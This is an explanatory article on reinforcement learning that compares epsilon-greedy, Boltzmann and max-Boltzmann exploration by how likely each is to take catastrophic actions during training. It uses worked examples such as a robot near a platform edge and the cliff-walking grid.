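# Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy exploration: how each limits the chance of catastrophic actions during training

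## Exploration, action values and catastrophic actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent explores by taking actions that do not look best, because it has no other way to check its estimates of them. Two simple exploration rules are widely used. Epsilon-greedy exploration usually picks the best-looking action and occasionally picks a random one. Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax exploration, gives every action some chance of being picked, with a larger chance for actions that look better. Both rules will sometimes pick an action that the agent already estimates to be terrible, but how often they do so can differ by orders of magnitude. This difference matters wherever one bad action can wreck a machine or injure a person.

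### A robot near a drop

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot stands in the outermost row of a raised platform of square tiles, with the edge on its right and its charger on the tile directly ahead. It can move one tile forward, back, left or right. Moving left takes it to an inner row, and moving right takes it over the edge.

The robot's tile is its state and the four moves are its actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to the outcome: 10 for reaching the charger, −10 for a fall, and 0 for anything else. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the charger or falls, and then a new one begins. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a large total reward, where later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ,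 a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is delayed by two steps is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes Q* for the true value, which is a fixed property of the task. The agent has only its estimate, which may be badly wrong. After long training the robot's estimates for its present tile should look like this:

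| Action | What follows | Action value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Charger at once | 10 | 0 |
| Back | Charger on the third move | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Left | Charger on the third move | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Right | Fall | −10 | 20 |

Forward is the greedy action because it has the highest estimated value. The last column shows each action's gap, Δ, which is the greedy action's value minus that action's value.

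### Why the agent takes actions that look worse

At the start of training the agent has none of these numbers. Suppose that all four estimates begin at 0 and that the robot happens to reach its charger a few times through the inner row. The estimate for left rises while the estimate for forward stays at 0. A robot that always took the greedy action would then keep going left and never find out that the charger is one tile ahead. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent that only exploits what it has learned keeps repeating one action and misses a better one whose estimated value is currently lower.

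Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, provably reaches the true values when the agent keeps one table entry for each pair of state and action, provided that, as Murphy notes, it visits every pair infinitely often. To meet this condition, the robot would have to go right in the outer row infinitely often too.

In a simulator this is harmless, since a fall takes only a fraction of a second and the program then resets the robot. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that researchers working on online reinforcement learning typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh with each episode.

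Physical equipment cannot be reset in this way. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) warn that an agent exploring at random can repeatedly select unsafe actions, and they single out robotics as a concern. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot platform for research on learning directly on hardware, requires that random exploration not compromise the robot's integrity, whether the robot's design or the algorithm ensures this. The robot still wore holes in its feet while learning. Researchers still usually study the problem in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing falls during training to limit hardware damage, but tests it only in a physics simulator and leaves the transfer to hardware for future work.

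The stakes are higher when training affects people. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of capping the drug dose at every step to prevent severe side effects. An agent that learns by administering a live server can also cause serious harm, because it can delete a customer database with one command, and recovery depends on the backups.

### The two rules

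Write m for the number of available actions. Epsilon-greedy exploration has one setting, ε, between 0 and 1. With probability ε the agent picks uniformly among all m actions, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. This gives

P(greedy action) = 1 − ε + ε/m

P(any other action) = ε/m

The greedy action gets an extra ε/m because the uniform draw can also select it. With ε = 0.1, the robot goes forward with probability 0.925 and makes each of the other three moves, including the one over the edge, with probability 0.025.

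Definitions of epsilon-greedy vary. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses a variant that excludes the best action from the random draw. If the draw is uniform over the other three moves, the robot goes over the edge with probability 0.033 at the same epsilon. When epsilon is 1, the standard rule makes all four moves equally likely, whereas under the variant the robot never takes the best one.

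Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ):

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all m actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how random the choice is. Some authors write β for 1/τ and multiply by β instead of dividing by τ. Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the denominator, so an action whose value is lower by d is exp(−d/τ) times as likely as the better one. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example with τ = 1, where the agent picks an action worth 2 less than another about 14% as often.

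As τ approaches 0, the ratio exp(−d/τ) approaches 0 for any positive difference d, so the agent always takes the greedy action (or chooses evenly among the top actions if several tie). The policy becomes uniform as τ grows without limit, because the ratio approaches 1 for every pair of actions. So at a very high temperature, the robot goes over the edge on about a quarter of its moves from the outer row, even with perfect estimates.

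Epsilon-greedy depends only on which action has the highest estimated value, while Boltzmann exploration depends on the sizes of the values. Murphy compares them on a choice between two actions, using estimated rewards with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimates are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy gives the worse action a probability of 0.05, and Boltzmann exploration gives it 0.00 to two decimal places. When they are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy still gives the worse action 0.05, but Boltzmann exploration gives it 0.45. If the estimates then shift to 5.05 and 4.95, so that the order flips, the first action's probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 under epsilon-greedy but rises only from 0.45 to 0.53 under Boltzmann exploration.

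The scale of the rewards therefore affects Boltzmann exploration but not epsilon-greedy exploration. If the robot's designer multiplies every reward by ten, all the action values grow tenfold. An epsilon-greedy robot then behaves exactly as before, while a Boltzmann robot behaves as if its temperature had been divided by ten.

Neither rule accounts for how much evidence supports an estimate. Both treat an action that the agent has tried a thousand times the same as one it has never tried if their current values are equal, a weakness that *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* points out. A dangerous action that the agent has not yet tried keeps the initial value the programmer gave it, unless the estimates come from a neural network, in which case learning from other states also affects its value.

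### How the values change: Q-learning and SARSA

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γ max_b Q(s′,b), the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes that action. SARSA moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of acting greedily while the agent follows a more exploratory policy. SARSA is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random actions.

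The Q-learning and SARSA targets differ when the robot moves forward onto its present tile from the one behind. With the values in the table, the Q-learning target for that move is always 0.9 × 10 = 9. The SARSA target is 9 if the robot's next move is forward, but −9 if it explores and goes over the edge. With ε = 0.1, the SARSA targets average about 8.5.

SARSA therefore assigns lower values to tiles beside the edge, and if the penalty for a fall is large enough, the robot learns to take the inner row. A Q-learning robot keeps to the shorter route along the edge because its values ignore its own random moves. Even with the same ε, the Q-learning robot can be considerably more likely to fall, since it spends many more steps beside the edge.

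### Catastrophic actions and three measures of risk

A catastrophic action is one whose outcome is unacceptable even once during training, usually because it is irreversible. Plaut and colleagues similarly define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including robotic vehicle crashes and serious medical errors as well as society-scale disasters. The holes in the Open Ant's feet probably fall outside the definition, because they formed gradually and the feet can be repaired.

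Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the world and on what people will accept, but its gap depends on the agent's current estimates. For the trained robot, going over the edge has a large gap of 20. For the untrained robot, all four estimates are 0, so the gap is 0 even though the drop is just as deep. The gap also depends on the penalty the designer chooses. If the penalty for a fall were −1 instead of −10, the trained robot's gap would be 11.

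Exposure is the number of training steps at which a catastrophic action is available to the agent. If the robot takes 10,000 training steps and begins 40 of them on a tile beside the edge, its exposure is 40.

These terms let us distinguish three quantities that people often confuse: the probability of the catastrophic action at one step, the expected number of times the agent takes it in a run, and the probability that the agent takes it at least once. Suppose the robot explores with ε = 0.1, its exposure is 40, and someone repairs it and puts it back on the platform after each fall. If going right is never the greedy action, the probability of a fall at each exposed step is 0.025. The expected number of falls is then 40 × 0.025 = 1, and the probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 0.64.

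A second robot makes no random moves but has unreliable value estimates. In one training run out of 40, a faulty estimate ranks the drop highest and the robot falls at all 40 exposures. In the other 39 runs it never falls. Averaged across many runs, its chance of falling at any given exposed step is again 0.025 and its expected number of falls per run is again 1, but the probability of at least one fall in a run is only 0.025. Someone who owns a single robot and must not lose it needs this last figure, which the other two do not determine.

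Research on safe reinforcement learning uses all three kinds of quantity. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes constraints that must hold at every step, limits on the expected total cost, and limits on the probability that the total cost passes a threshold. Limits on expected cost are common, but Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many requirements in robotics concern a probability, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle at any point in an episode. They note that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on such a probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

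For irreparable harm, Plaut and colleagues calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the learning period by multiplying together the chances of avoiding it at each step, given that none has happened so far. Conditioning this way means the steps need not be independent. It also covers the case in which the first fall destroys the only robot and ends the run. The number of falls is then 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a fall.

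In some applications, a low probability of catastrophic actions is not enough. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as fields for which researchers have required the agent to satisfy a safety constraint at every time step, even during learning. Such constraints are hard to learn under, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and engineers often enforce them from outside with a safety filter. Neither exploration rule can guarantee such a constraint on its own if a forbidden action is among the choices, because every available action keeps some probability as long as ε or τ is above zero. How small that probability can be depends on ε and the number of actions under epsilon-greedy, and on τ and the gap between action values under Boltzmann exploration.

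## The probability of a known bad action at a single step

Suppose that an agent has learned the true action values, and that one of its available actions is catastrophic and is not the greedy action. As long as the values are correct, a few lines of algebra bound the probability that the agent takes it at a single step. (Errors in the values are a separate problem, and a serious one once a neural network supplies them.)

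### Bounds for each rule

An epsilon-greedy agent takes a given non-greedy action only when it explores and a uniform draw over all m actions lands on that action. The probability is therefore exactly ε/m, however bad the action is.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) places epsilon-greedy in a wider family of rules that choose actions by rank alone. Such a rule fixes one probability for the highest-valued action, another for the second-highest, and so on. Epsilon-greedy gives every rank below the first the same probability, but a designer with four actions could instead pick 0.925, 0.05, 0.024 and 0.001, which would cap the probability of the lowest-ranked action at one in a thousand. The cap would be the same whether that action was disastrous or only slightly worse than the rest.

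Boltzmann exploration is outside this family because it uses the values themselves. To get its bounds, divide the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the greedy action's term. Each value then turns into a gap:

P(a | s) = exp(−Δ_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(−Δ_b/τ)

The greedy action has a gap of 0, so it contributes exactly 1 to the sum. Each of the other m − 1 terms lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at least 1 and at most m, and an action with gap Δ satisfies

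exp(−Δ/τ)/m ≤ P(a | s) ≤ exp(−Δ/τ)

The lower bound comes from replacing every term in the sum with the largest one, a step Singh and colleagues use to ensure that an agent never stops trying any action. The upper bound is more useful for safety. It falls exponentially as the gap grows, dropping by a factor of ten for every additional 2.3τ. Counting both the action's own term and the greedy action's term in the sum gives a slightly tighter upper bound, 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)), so the probability of a non-greedy action never exceeds one half.

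### The crossover temperature

Boltzmann exploration is sure to be at least as safe as epsilon-greedy when its upper bound is no larger than ε/m. Setting exp(−Δ/τ) equal to ε/m and solving for the temperature gives

τ = Δ / ln(m/ε)

Below this temperature, Boltzmann exploration gives the bad action a probability of less than ε/m, whatever the values of the other actions. The lower bound gives a second threshold, Δ/ln(1/ε), above which Boltzmann exploration is always riskier than epsilon-greedy. Between the two thresholds, which rule is riskier depends on the values of the other actions, because better alternatives reduce the probability of the bad one.

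For the robot beside the drop, with a gap of 20, four actions and ε = 0.1, the temperature thresholds are about 5.4 and 8.7. With the values in the robot's table, the two rules give the bad action the same probability at a temperature of about 7.3. The first threshold is not very sensitive to ε, because ε enters only through a logarithm. Cutting ε by a factor of ten, to 0.01, lowers the threshold from 5.4 to 3.3.

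In a state with action values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −9.0, the two rules can give the worst action very different probabilities, and which rule gives the higher probability can easily change. In the last column, the worst value is −1 instead of −9.0.

| Action value | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1, worst value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.332 | 0.316 |
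| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.301 | 0.286 |
| −9.0 | 0.025 | 0.00002 | 0.047 |

With the original values, the bad action is about 1,500 times less likely under Boltzmann exploration than under epsilon-greedy. Its gap is 10, so any temperature below 2.7 would keep it less likely than under epsilon-greedy. Raising the worst value to −1 cuts the gap to 2. Boltzmann exploration is then sure to be riskier at any temperature above 0.87, and at τ = 1 it gives the action nearly twice the probability that epsilon-greedy does. The probability under epsilon-greedy would not change, because the ranking of the actions is the same.

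### Reward scale and clipping

Changes of this kind are routine in deep reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a Q-learning agent whose action values come from a neural network that takes screen images as input. They trained it on seven Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. To use one learning rate for all of them, they replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They warned that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) makes the same point about later versions, which treat rewards of 1 and 1,000 identically. Penalties of −1 for a scratch and −1,000 for a crash would likewise both become −1.

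DQN explored with epsilon-greedy, so reward clipping did not change the chance of picking a given non-greedy action. The games had between 4 and 18 valid actions, so at the final setting of ε = 0.1 that chance was between 0.025 and about 0.006. Clipping can, however, change which action is greedy. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counts as 1. The agent therefore maximises how often it gets rewards rather than their total, and sometimes learns a qualitatively different policy.

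Reward clipping could increase the chance of a catastrophic action more than any amount of exploration. For example, one route might earn 1 on each of three steps and then −100, while a safe route earns 1 in total. Without discounting, the first route is worth −97. After rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, it is worth 2 and the safe route is still worth 1, so an epsilon-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 takes the first step on the catastrophic route with probability 0.925. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts clipping in many Atari experiments but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in healthcare or drone control.

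Clipping rewards can make Boltzmann exploration less safe even when it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The size of the effect depends on the rest of the task, because clipping applies to single rewards, while an action value is a discounted sum of many rewards. With γ = 0.99, an agent that can earn a clipped reward of 1 at every step has a discounted return of 100. An action that ends the episode with a reward of −1 then has a value 101 lower, and Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1 will practically never choose it. But nearly all of that gap is future reward the agent would lose. The gap would be the same whether the accident broke a wheel or killed a bystander, and it would shrink towards 1 in a state with little reward left to earn.

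A proportional change in temperature exactly cancels a change of scale, but clipping is harder to correct because it shrinks the large gaps and leaves the small ones unchanged. In the worked example, dividing τ by five restores the worst action's probability to exp(−10) times that of the greedy one, but it also changes the probabilities of the three good actions from 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which reduces exploration among harmless actions.

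Pop-Art, a common alternative to clipping proposed by van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps more of the information about reward magnitude. It trains on the true rewards but normalises the learning targets by a running mean μ and scale σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep the unnormalised predictions unchanged. A Boltzmann rule applied to those predictions uses the gaps Δ at their true scale. If the rule is applied to the normalised outputs instead, each gap becomes Δ/σ. This is equivalent to using a temperature of στ, which drifts as σ changes during training. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that with a step size of 0.0001 for updating μ and σ, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, so even a penalty of a million cannot push one below −100.

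The other alternative is for the agent to learn compressed action values. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards at the time, used in large agents such as Agent57. A compression function that preserves order has no effect on epsilon-greedy choices, but it narrows the gaps between values, which a Boltzmann rule depends on. For example, the function sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1), which grows roughly like a square root, turns 1.0 into 0.41 and −9.0 into −2.16, so the gap drops from 10 to 2.6. At τ = 1 the bad action's probability rises to 0.026, about the same as under epsilon-greedy. Converting the values back before applying the softmax avoids this.

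Multiplying all the rewards by a large number widens every gap between action values, but the scale of the rewards also affects whether a neural network learns at all. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests A2C, which learns a policy directly with the help of a value estimate, on a simple game called Catch. Over 12 runs per setting, A2C scored 0.99 with the ordinary rewards, 0.002 with rewards a thousand times larger and 0.008 with rewards a thousand times smaller. Adding Pop-Art raised the score with large rewards to 0.996 but did not help with the small ones. A2C does not explore by applying a softmax to action values, so the test does not directly measure the safety of Boltzmann exploration, but it suggests that lowering the temperature is a safer way to sharpen the policy than scaling up the rewards.

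### Comparing the rules at equal exploration

The settings in the worked example, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, are not really comparable, because the Boltzmann agent takes a non-greedy action 63% of the time and the epsilon-greedy agent 7.5% of the time. The comparison is fairer at a temperature where both agents take non-greedy actions equally often in that state. If one action is strictly best, exactly one such temperature exists for any ε between 0 and 1, because the non-greedy share under Boltzmann exploration rises steadily from 0 towards (m − 1)/m as the temperature increases.

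At that temperature, Boltzmann exploration never gives the lowest-valued action more than ε/m. The proof is short:

1. Epsilon-greedy gives the m − 1 non-greedy actions a combined probability of (m − 1)ε/m, and by assumption Boltzmann exploration gives them the same total.
2. Their average probability is therefore ε/m under both rules.
3. Boltzmann probabilities increase with value, so the lowest-valued action gets no more than this average.

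Equality holds only when all the non-greedy actions have the same value. With two actions there is just one non-greedy action, so the two rules are identical.

In the worked example, the matching temperature is about 0.039. At that temperature, the agent takes the action worth 0.9 with probability 0.070, the one worth 0.8 with probability 0.005, and the worst action with probability below 10⁻¹¹². If the worst action's value rises to −1, its probability is still only about 3 × 10⁻²³. The reversal in the table therefore required both a smaller gap and a temperature far too high for that state.

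The advantage can be slight, though. If the values are 10, 0, 0 and −1, the three non-greedy actions are nearly tied, and the worst of them has probability 0.020 under matched Boltzmann exploration, compared with 0.025 under epsilon-greedy. The guarantee also covers only the lowest-ranked action. By the same averaging argument, the best non-greedy action gets at least ε/m, and in the worked example it gets almost three times that. Matched Boltzmann exploration is therefore at least as likely as epsilon-greedy to take a catastrophic action that ranks second, and usually more likely.

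If the two rules are matched by entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is, Boltzmann exploration again gives the lowest-valued action a probability of at most ε/m. If it gave that action more, it would give every action more than ε/m. Its probabilities would then be more even than epsilon-greedy's, so the two entropies could not be equal. Wang and Vinel (2020), in *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*, derive the softmax from a trade-off between expected value and entropy. It follows that no other rule with the same entropy in a state has a higher expected value there, though another rule may still give a particular bad action a lower probability.

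### Why one temperature does not fit every state

The matching temperature depends on the gaps, which differ from state to state. It is about 0.59 on the robot's tile beside the drop, where the two harmless detours have gaps of 1.9, and about 0.039 in the worked example. An agent that uses 0.59 everywhere takes non-greedy actions 61% of the time in the worked example's state. If it uses 0.039 everywhere, the robot tries a detour from its tile roughly once in 10²¹ visits. Epsilon-greedy takes a non-greedy action 7.5% of the time in both states.

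*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) notes that Boltzmann exploration works well when the best action is well separated from the others, and somewhat less well when the values are close. With a single temperature, the crossover formula has to hold for the smallest gap that any catastrophic action has in any state. One catastrophic action with a small gap can therefore force the temperature so low that the agent hardly explores in other states. A designer could instead compute a separate temperature for each state, adjusting τ until the non-greedy share reaches the intended value. This takes little computation when there are only a few actions.

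### Bad actions with small gaps

Some actions have small gaps even though people would consider them terrible. An action value assumes that the agent acts well afterwards, so it drops very little for harm that later actions can make up for. If the designer sets a penalty of 1 for collisions, bumping into a child on the way to the charger has a gap of about 1. At τ = 1, the robot is then more than a third as likely to bump into the child as to take the greedy action. The values are correct for the chosen rewards, but the penalty understates how bad the injury is.

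Delay has a similar effect. A penalty H that arrives k steps later contributes only γᵏH to the gap. Suppose that with γ = 0.9, one of the robot's four actions ruins its battery 100 steps later, at a penalty of 1,000, and is otherwise as good as the greedy action. The gap is about 0.027. At τ = 1, Boltzmann exploration gives this action a probability between 0.24 and 0.49, while epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 gives it 0.025. Raising the penalty to about 139,000 would guarantee a probability no higher than 0.025 under Boltzmann exploration at that temperature. Raising γ to 0.99 would work much better, since the original penalty of 1,000 would then produce a gap of 366.

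The gap can also stay small until just before the harm occurs. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9, in which one action leads to a state where the agent can make a harmful mistake. That action is worth 75.8 and the safer alternative 74.9 when the values are calculated as if the agent will never make the mistake. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory and the values include the effect of that exploration, the safer action is worth more, but only by 58.8 to 58.6. A Boltzmann agent at τ = 1 would enter the dangerous state 71% of the time with the first pair of values and 45% of the time with the second. On-policy learning corrects the ranking here, but the gap is too small for Boltzmann exploration at this temperature to make the dangerous action rare.

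### Max-Boltzmann exploration

Wiering (1999), in *Explorations in efficient reinforcement learning*, introduced max-Boltzmann exploration, which combines epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration. It takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise samples from the Boltzmann distribution instead of choosing uniformly. A non-greedy action therefore has probability ε times its Boltzmann probability, or at most ε exp(−Δ/τ).

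Because a softmax never gives the lowest-valued of m actions a probability above 1/m, Max-Boltzmann never gives it more than ε/m, at any temperature and in any state, with no need for matching. In the worked example, the worst action has probability 0.0000017. After its value rises to −1, the probability is 0.0047, still about a fifth of the epsilon-greedy figure. The limit is weaker for a bad action with a small gap, because the softmax can give it close to one half and Max-Boltzmann can therefore give it close to ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the action that ruins the battery has a probability of at most 0.05, which is twice the epsilon-greedy figure but far below the 0.24 or more under pure Boltzmann exploration.

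*Dealing with uncertainty* (2023), which covers the rule in agents with recurrent neural networks, presents it as a way to stop epsilon-greedy from choosing poor actions too often. Part of the gain in safety comes from exploring less, since the softmax draw can also return the greedy action. At a very low temperature it nearly always does, so exploration almost stops. Amin and colleagues list the need to tune both ε and τ as a drawback. They also describe a variant, VDBE-Softmax, that sets ε separately for each state and raises it where the agent's value predictions have recently been poor, which loosens the ε/m limit in those states.

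Groot Kormelink, Drugan and Wiering, in *Exploration Methods for Connectionist Q-learning in Bomberman*, compared Max-Boltzmann with six other exploration methods in a game where the agent kills three opponents by placing bombs. The agent chose among six moves and received 100 for a kill and −300 for its own death. In this game, the gap in value between a fatal move and a safe one opens late. A bomb explodes five steps after the agent places it, and the agent can usually walk away in time, so placing it has little effect on the value. The gap becomes large at the last step from which the agent can still escape, then nearly closes once escape is impossible, because every move ends in death.

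Both epsilon-greedy and Max-Boltzmann used ε = 0.3, and the Max-Boltzmann temperature fell from 200 to 1 over a million training games. Suppose a deadly move has a value 300 below that of the other five moves, which are equally good. Epsilon-greedy chooses the deadly move with probability 0.05. Max-Boltzmann chooses it with probability of about 0.013 at a temperature of 200 and effectively zero at a temperature of 1. Averaged over 20 simulations, Max-Boltzmann finished with a win rate of 0.88 and 96 points per game, compared with 0.79 and 3 points for epsilon-greedy. Most of Max-Boltzmann's late improvement came in the last tenth of training, when the temperature was low.

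Those scores come from test games in which the agent did not explore, so they measure how well it had learned to play, not how often it died while learning. Some of Max-Boltzmann's advantage over epsilon-greedy probably came from reducing exploration over time. A version of epsilon-greedy that lowered ε from 0.3 to 0.05 reached a win rate of 0.86, within the margin of error of Max-Boltzmann's, but scored only 66 points.

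## How many times the action is tried over a training run

The expected number of times an agent takes a catastrophic action is the sum of the action's one-step probabilities over the steps where it is available. The bounds on those probabilities assume correct action values, which the agent lacks at the start of training, so it helps to count tries made before the values reflect the danger separately from later ones. The number of early tries depends mostly on the starting values and the learning rate, while the number of later tries depends mostly on how often the action is available and on ε or τ. If one try destroys the robot, the agent can reach the later period only if something other than trying the action has lowered its ranking.

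### Before the values reflect the danger

Many programs start every action value at the same number, often 0. The gaps between them are then 0, so Boltzmann exploration gives each of the m actions a probability of 1/m at any temperature. On its first visit to the tile beside the drop, the robot goes over the edge with probability 0.25. If the values stayed tied for ten visits, the chance of at least one fall would be 94%.

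Under epsilon-greedy, the first choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Random tie-breaking again gives each action a probability of 0.25. If the program instead takes the first tied action in its list, that action has a probability of 0.925 at ε = 0.1 and the others have 0.025 each, so the robot's first move may depend on the order in which the four directions are listed.

A gap in value can also open when the agent learns that some other action is good. Suppose the robot has reached its charger often enough to value forward at 10 and has never gone right. Going right still has its starting value of 0, so its gap is 10. Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1 chooses it with a probability of about 0.00005, while epsilon-greedy chooses it with a probability of 0.025. A Boltzmann robot that finds the charger early may therefore never fall, although it has no evidence that the drop is dangerous.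 This depends on luck, because a robot that starts with tied values is equally likely to reach the charger or the drop first.

Otherwise the gap has to open from below, through falls. Let α be the learning rate, the fraction of the distance to the target that each update covers, and let H be the penalty. Starting from 0, the estimate after n falls is

−H(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

With H = 10, α = 0.1 and the other three moves still at 0, a Boltzmann robot at τ = 1 goes over the edge with probability 0.25 before its first fall, 0.109 after one, 0.047 after two and 0.022 after three. It needs three falls to get below epsilon-greedy's 0.025. At α = 0.5 it needs one fall, and at α = 0.01 it needs 30. Epsilon-greedy needs only one fall at any learning rate, because any drop below 0 ranks the move last.

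The first fall creates a gap of αH, so a single fall guarantees that Boltzmann exploration is as safe as epsilon-greedy if αH is at least τ ln(m/ε). A designer who lowers the learning rate to make training more stable may therefore have to raise the penalty or lower the temperature. The robot also has to learn the danger separately on every tile along the edge, because a table doesn't generalize from one tile to the next.

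### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, describe setting all the starting value estimates very high as a popular way to boost exploration. Each time the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls towards its true value, so the agent keeps choosing the actions it has tried least. This works even without random moves, and the robot is certain to fall at least once if it returns to the edge often enough.

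Suppose all four moves start at 20 and the robot always takes the greedy one, with α = 0.1. Successive falls lower the estimate for going right to 17, 14.3, 11.9 and 9.7. The estimate for going forward drops toward 10 but never below it, so the robot stops going right after its fourth fall. If the values start at 1,000 instead, it falls 38 times on that tile before it stops. Szita and Lőrincz give this slow correction as the method's apparent drawback.

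Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the same problem by accident. An Atari agent without random moves sometimes formed an abnormally high estimate for one action, then repeated that action for a very large number of episodes because each update changed the estimate only slightly.

Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the rewards. Zero is optimistic in any task that penalizes the agent for every step, because all the true values are then negative. The estimated value of each action the agent tries falls below 0, while that of an untried dangerous action stays at 0, so the dangerous action looks best. Adding a small penalty per step to make a robot finish faster can therefore lead it to try the dangerous action sooner.

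If all the robot's values start at a pessimistic −10, its first choice is still uniform, but going right already has its correct value without a single fall. Once the robot learns that going forward is worth 10, the gap of 20 makes a fall practically impossible under Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1. But the two harmless detours have the same gap, so the robot will not try them either. If it had learned a detour first, it would almost certainly never discover the charger one tile ahead. Epsilon-greedy would discover the charger, but it would also keep choosing the drop with probability 0.025. Giving only the dangerous move a low starting value avoids this trade-off, but someone must already know which move is dangerous.

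### Harms that follow only rarely

Some actions are harmless on nearly every try. For example, a shortcut might earn 0.5 more than any other move but lead to an accident with a penalty of 1,000 once in a thousand tries. Its true value is 0.5 lower than that of the best alternative, but until the first accident it looks 0.5 better to the agent. Once its estimates reflect this, an epsilon-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 will take the shortcut on 92.5% of visits. The chance of seeing no accident is still 50% after 693 tries and 37% after 1,000. Neither epsilon-greedy nor Boltzmann exploration protects the agent during this period, because both favour the action with the higher estimated value.

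With α = 0.1, the first accident then lowers the estimate by 100, which is an overreaction. A Boltzmann agent at τ = 1 practically never takes the shortcut again. An epsilon-greedy agent keeps trying it at random, and each harmless try recovers a tenth of the remaining drop. After 51 harmless tries, or about 2,000 visits, the shortcut is the greedy action again and the agent takes it nearly every time. An estimate with α = 0.1 mostly reflects the last ten or twenty tries, too few to represent a one-in-a-thousand event. A learning rate well below 0.001 would average over enough tries, but the agent would then need thousands of them, including several accidents, to learn the true value.

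The shortcut's value also ends up only 0.5 below the best action's, so at τ = 1 a Boltzmann agent that knew all the values exactly would still take the shortcut more than half as often as the best action.

### The cliff-walking grid

Once the values reflect the danger, the expected number of tries is the exposure multiplied by the one-step probability. The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The grid is 4 squares high and 12 wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start.

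The shortest route goes up one square, along the cliff edge and down again, in 13 steps. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent has a 0.025 chance of falling at each step from an edge square. Over the ten edge squares, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Including the start square, which is also next to the cliff, raises this to 24%. Since the agent has to try again after each fall, it falls roughly once for every three crossings it completes.

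Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and SARSA learns to go around, away from the edge, for the same reason as on the robot's platform. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning found the values of the shortest route but earned less per episode during training than SARSA. The edge route saves 4 points compared with the 17-step route along the top row, but falls from it lose about 32 points per crossing. On the top-row route, the start square is the only place where a single random move can be fatal.

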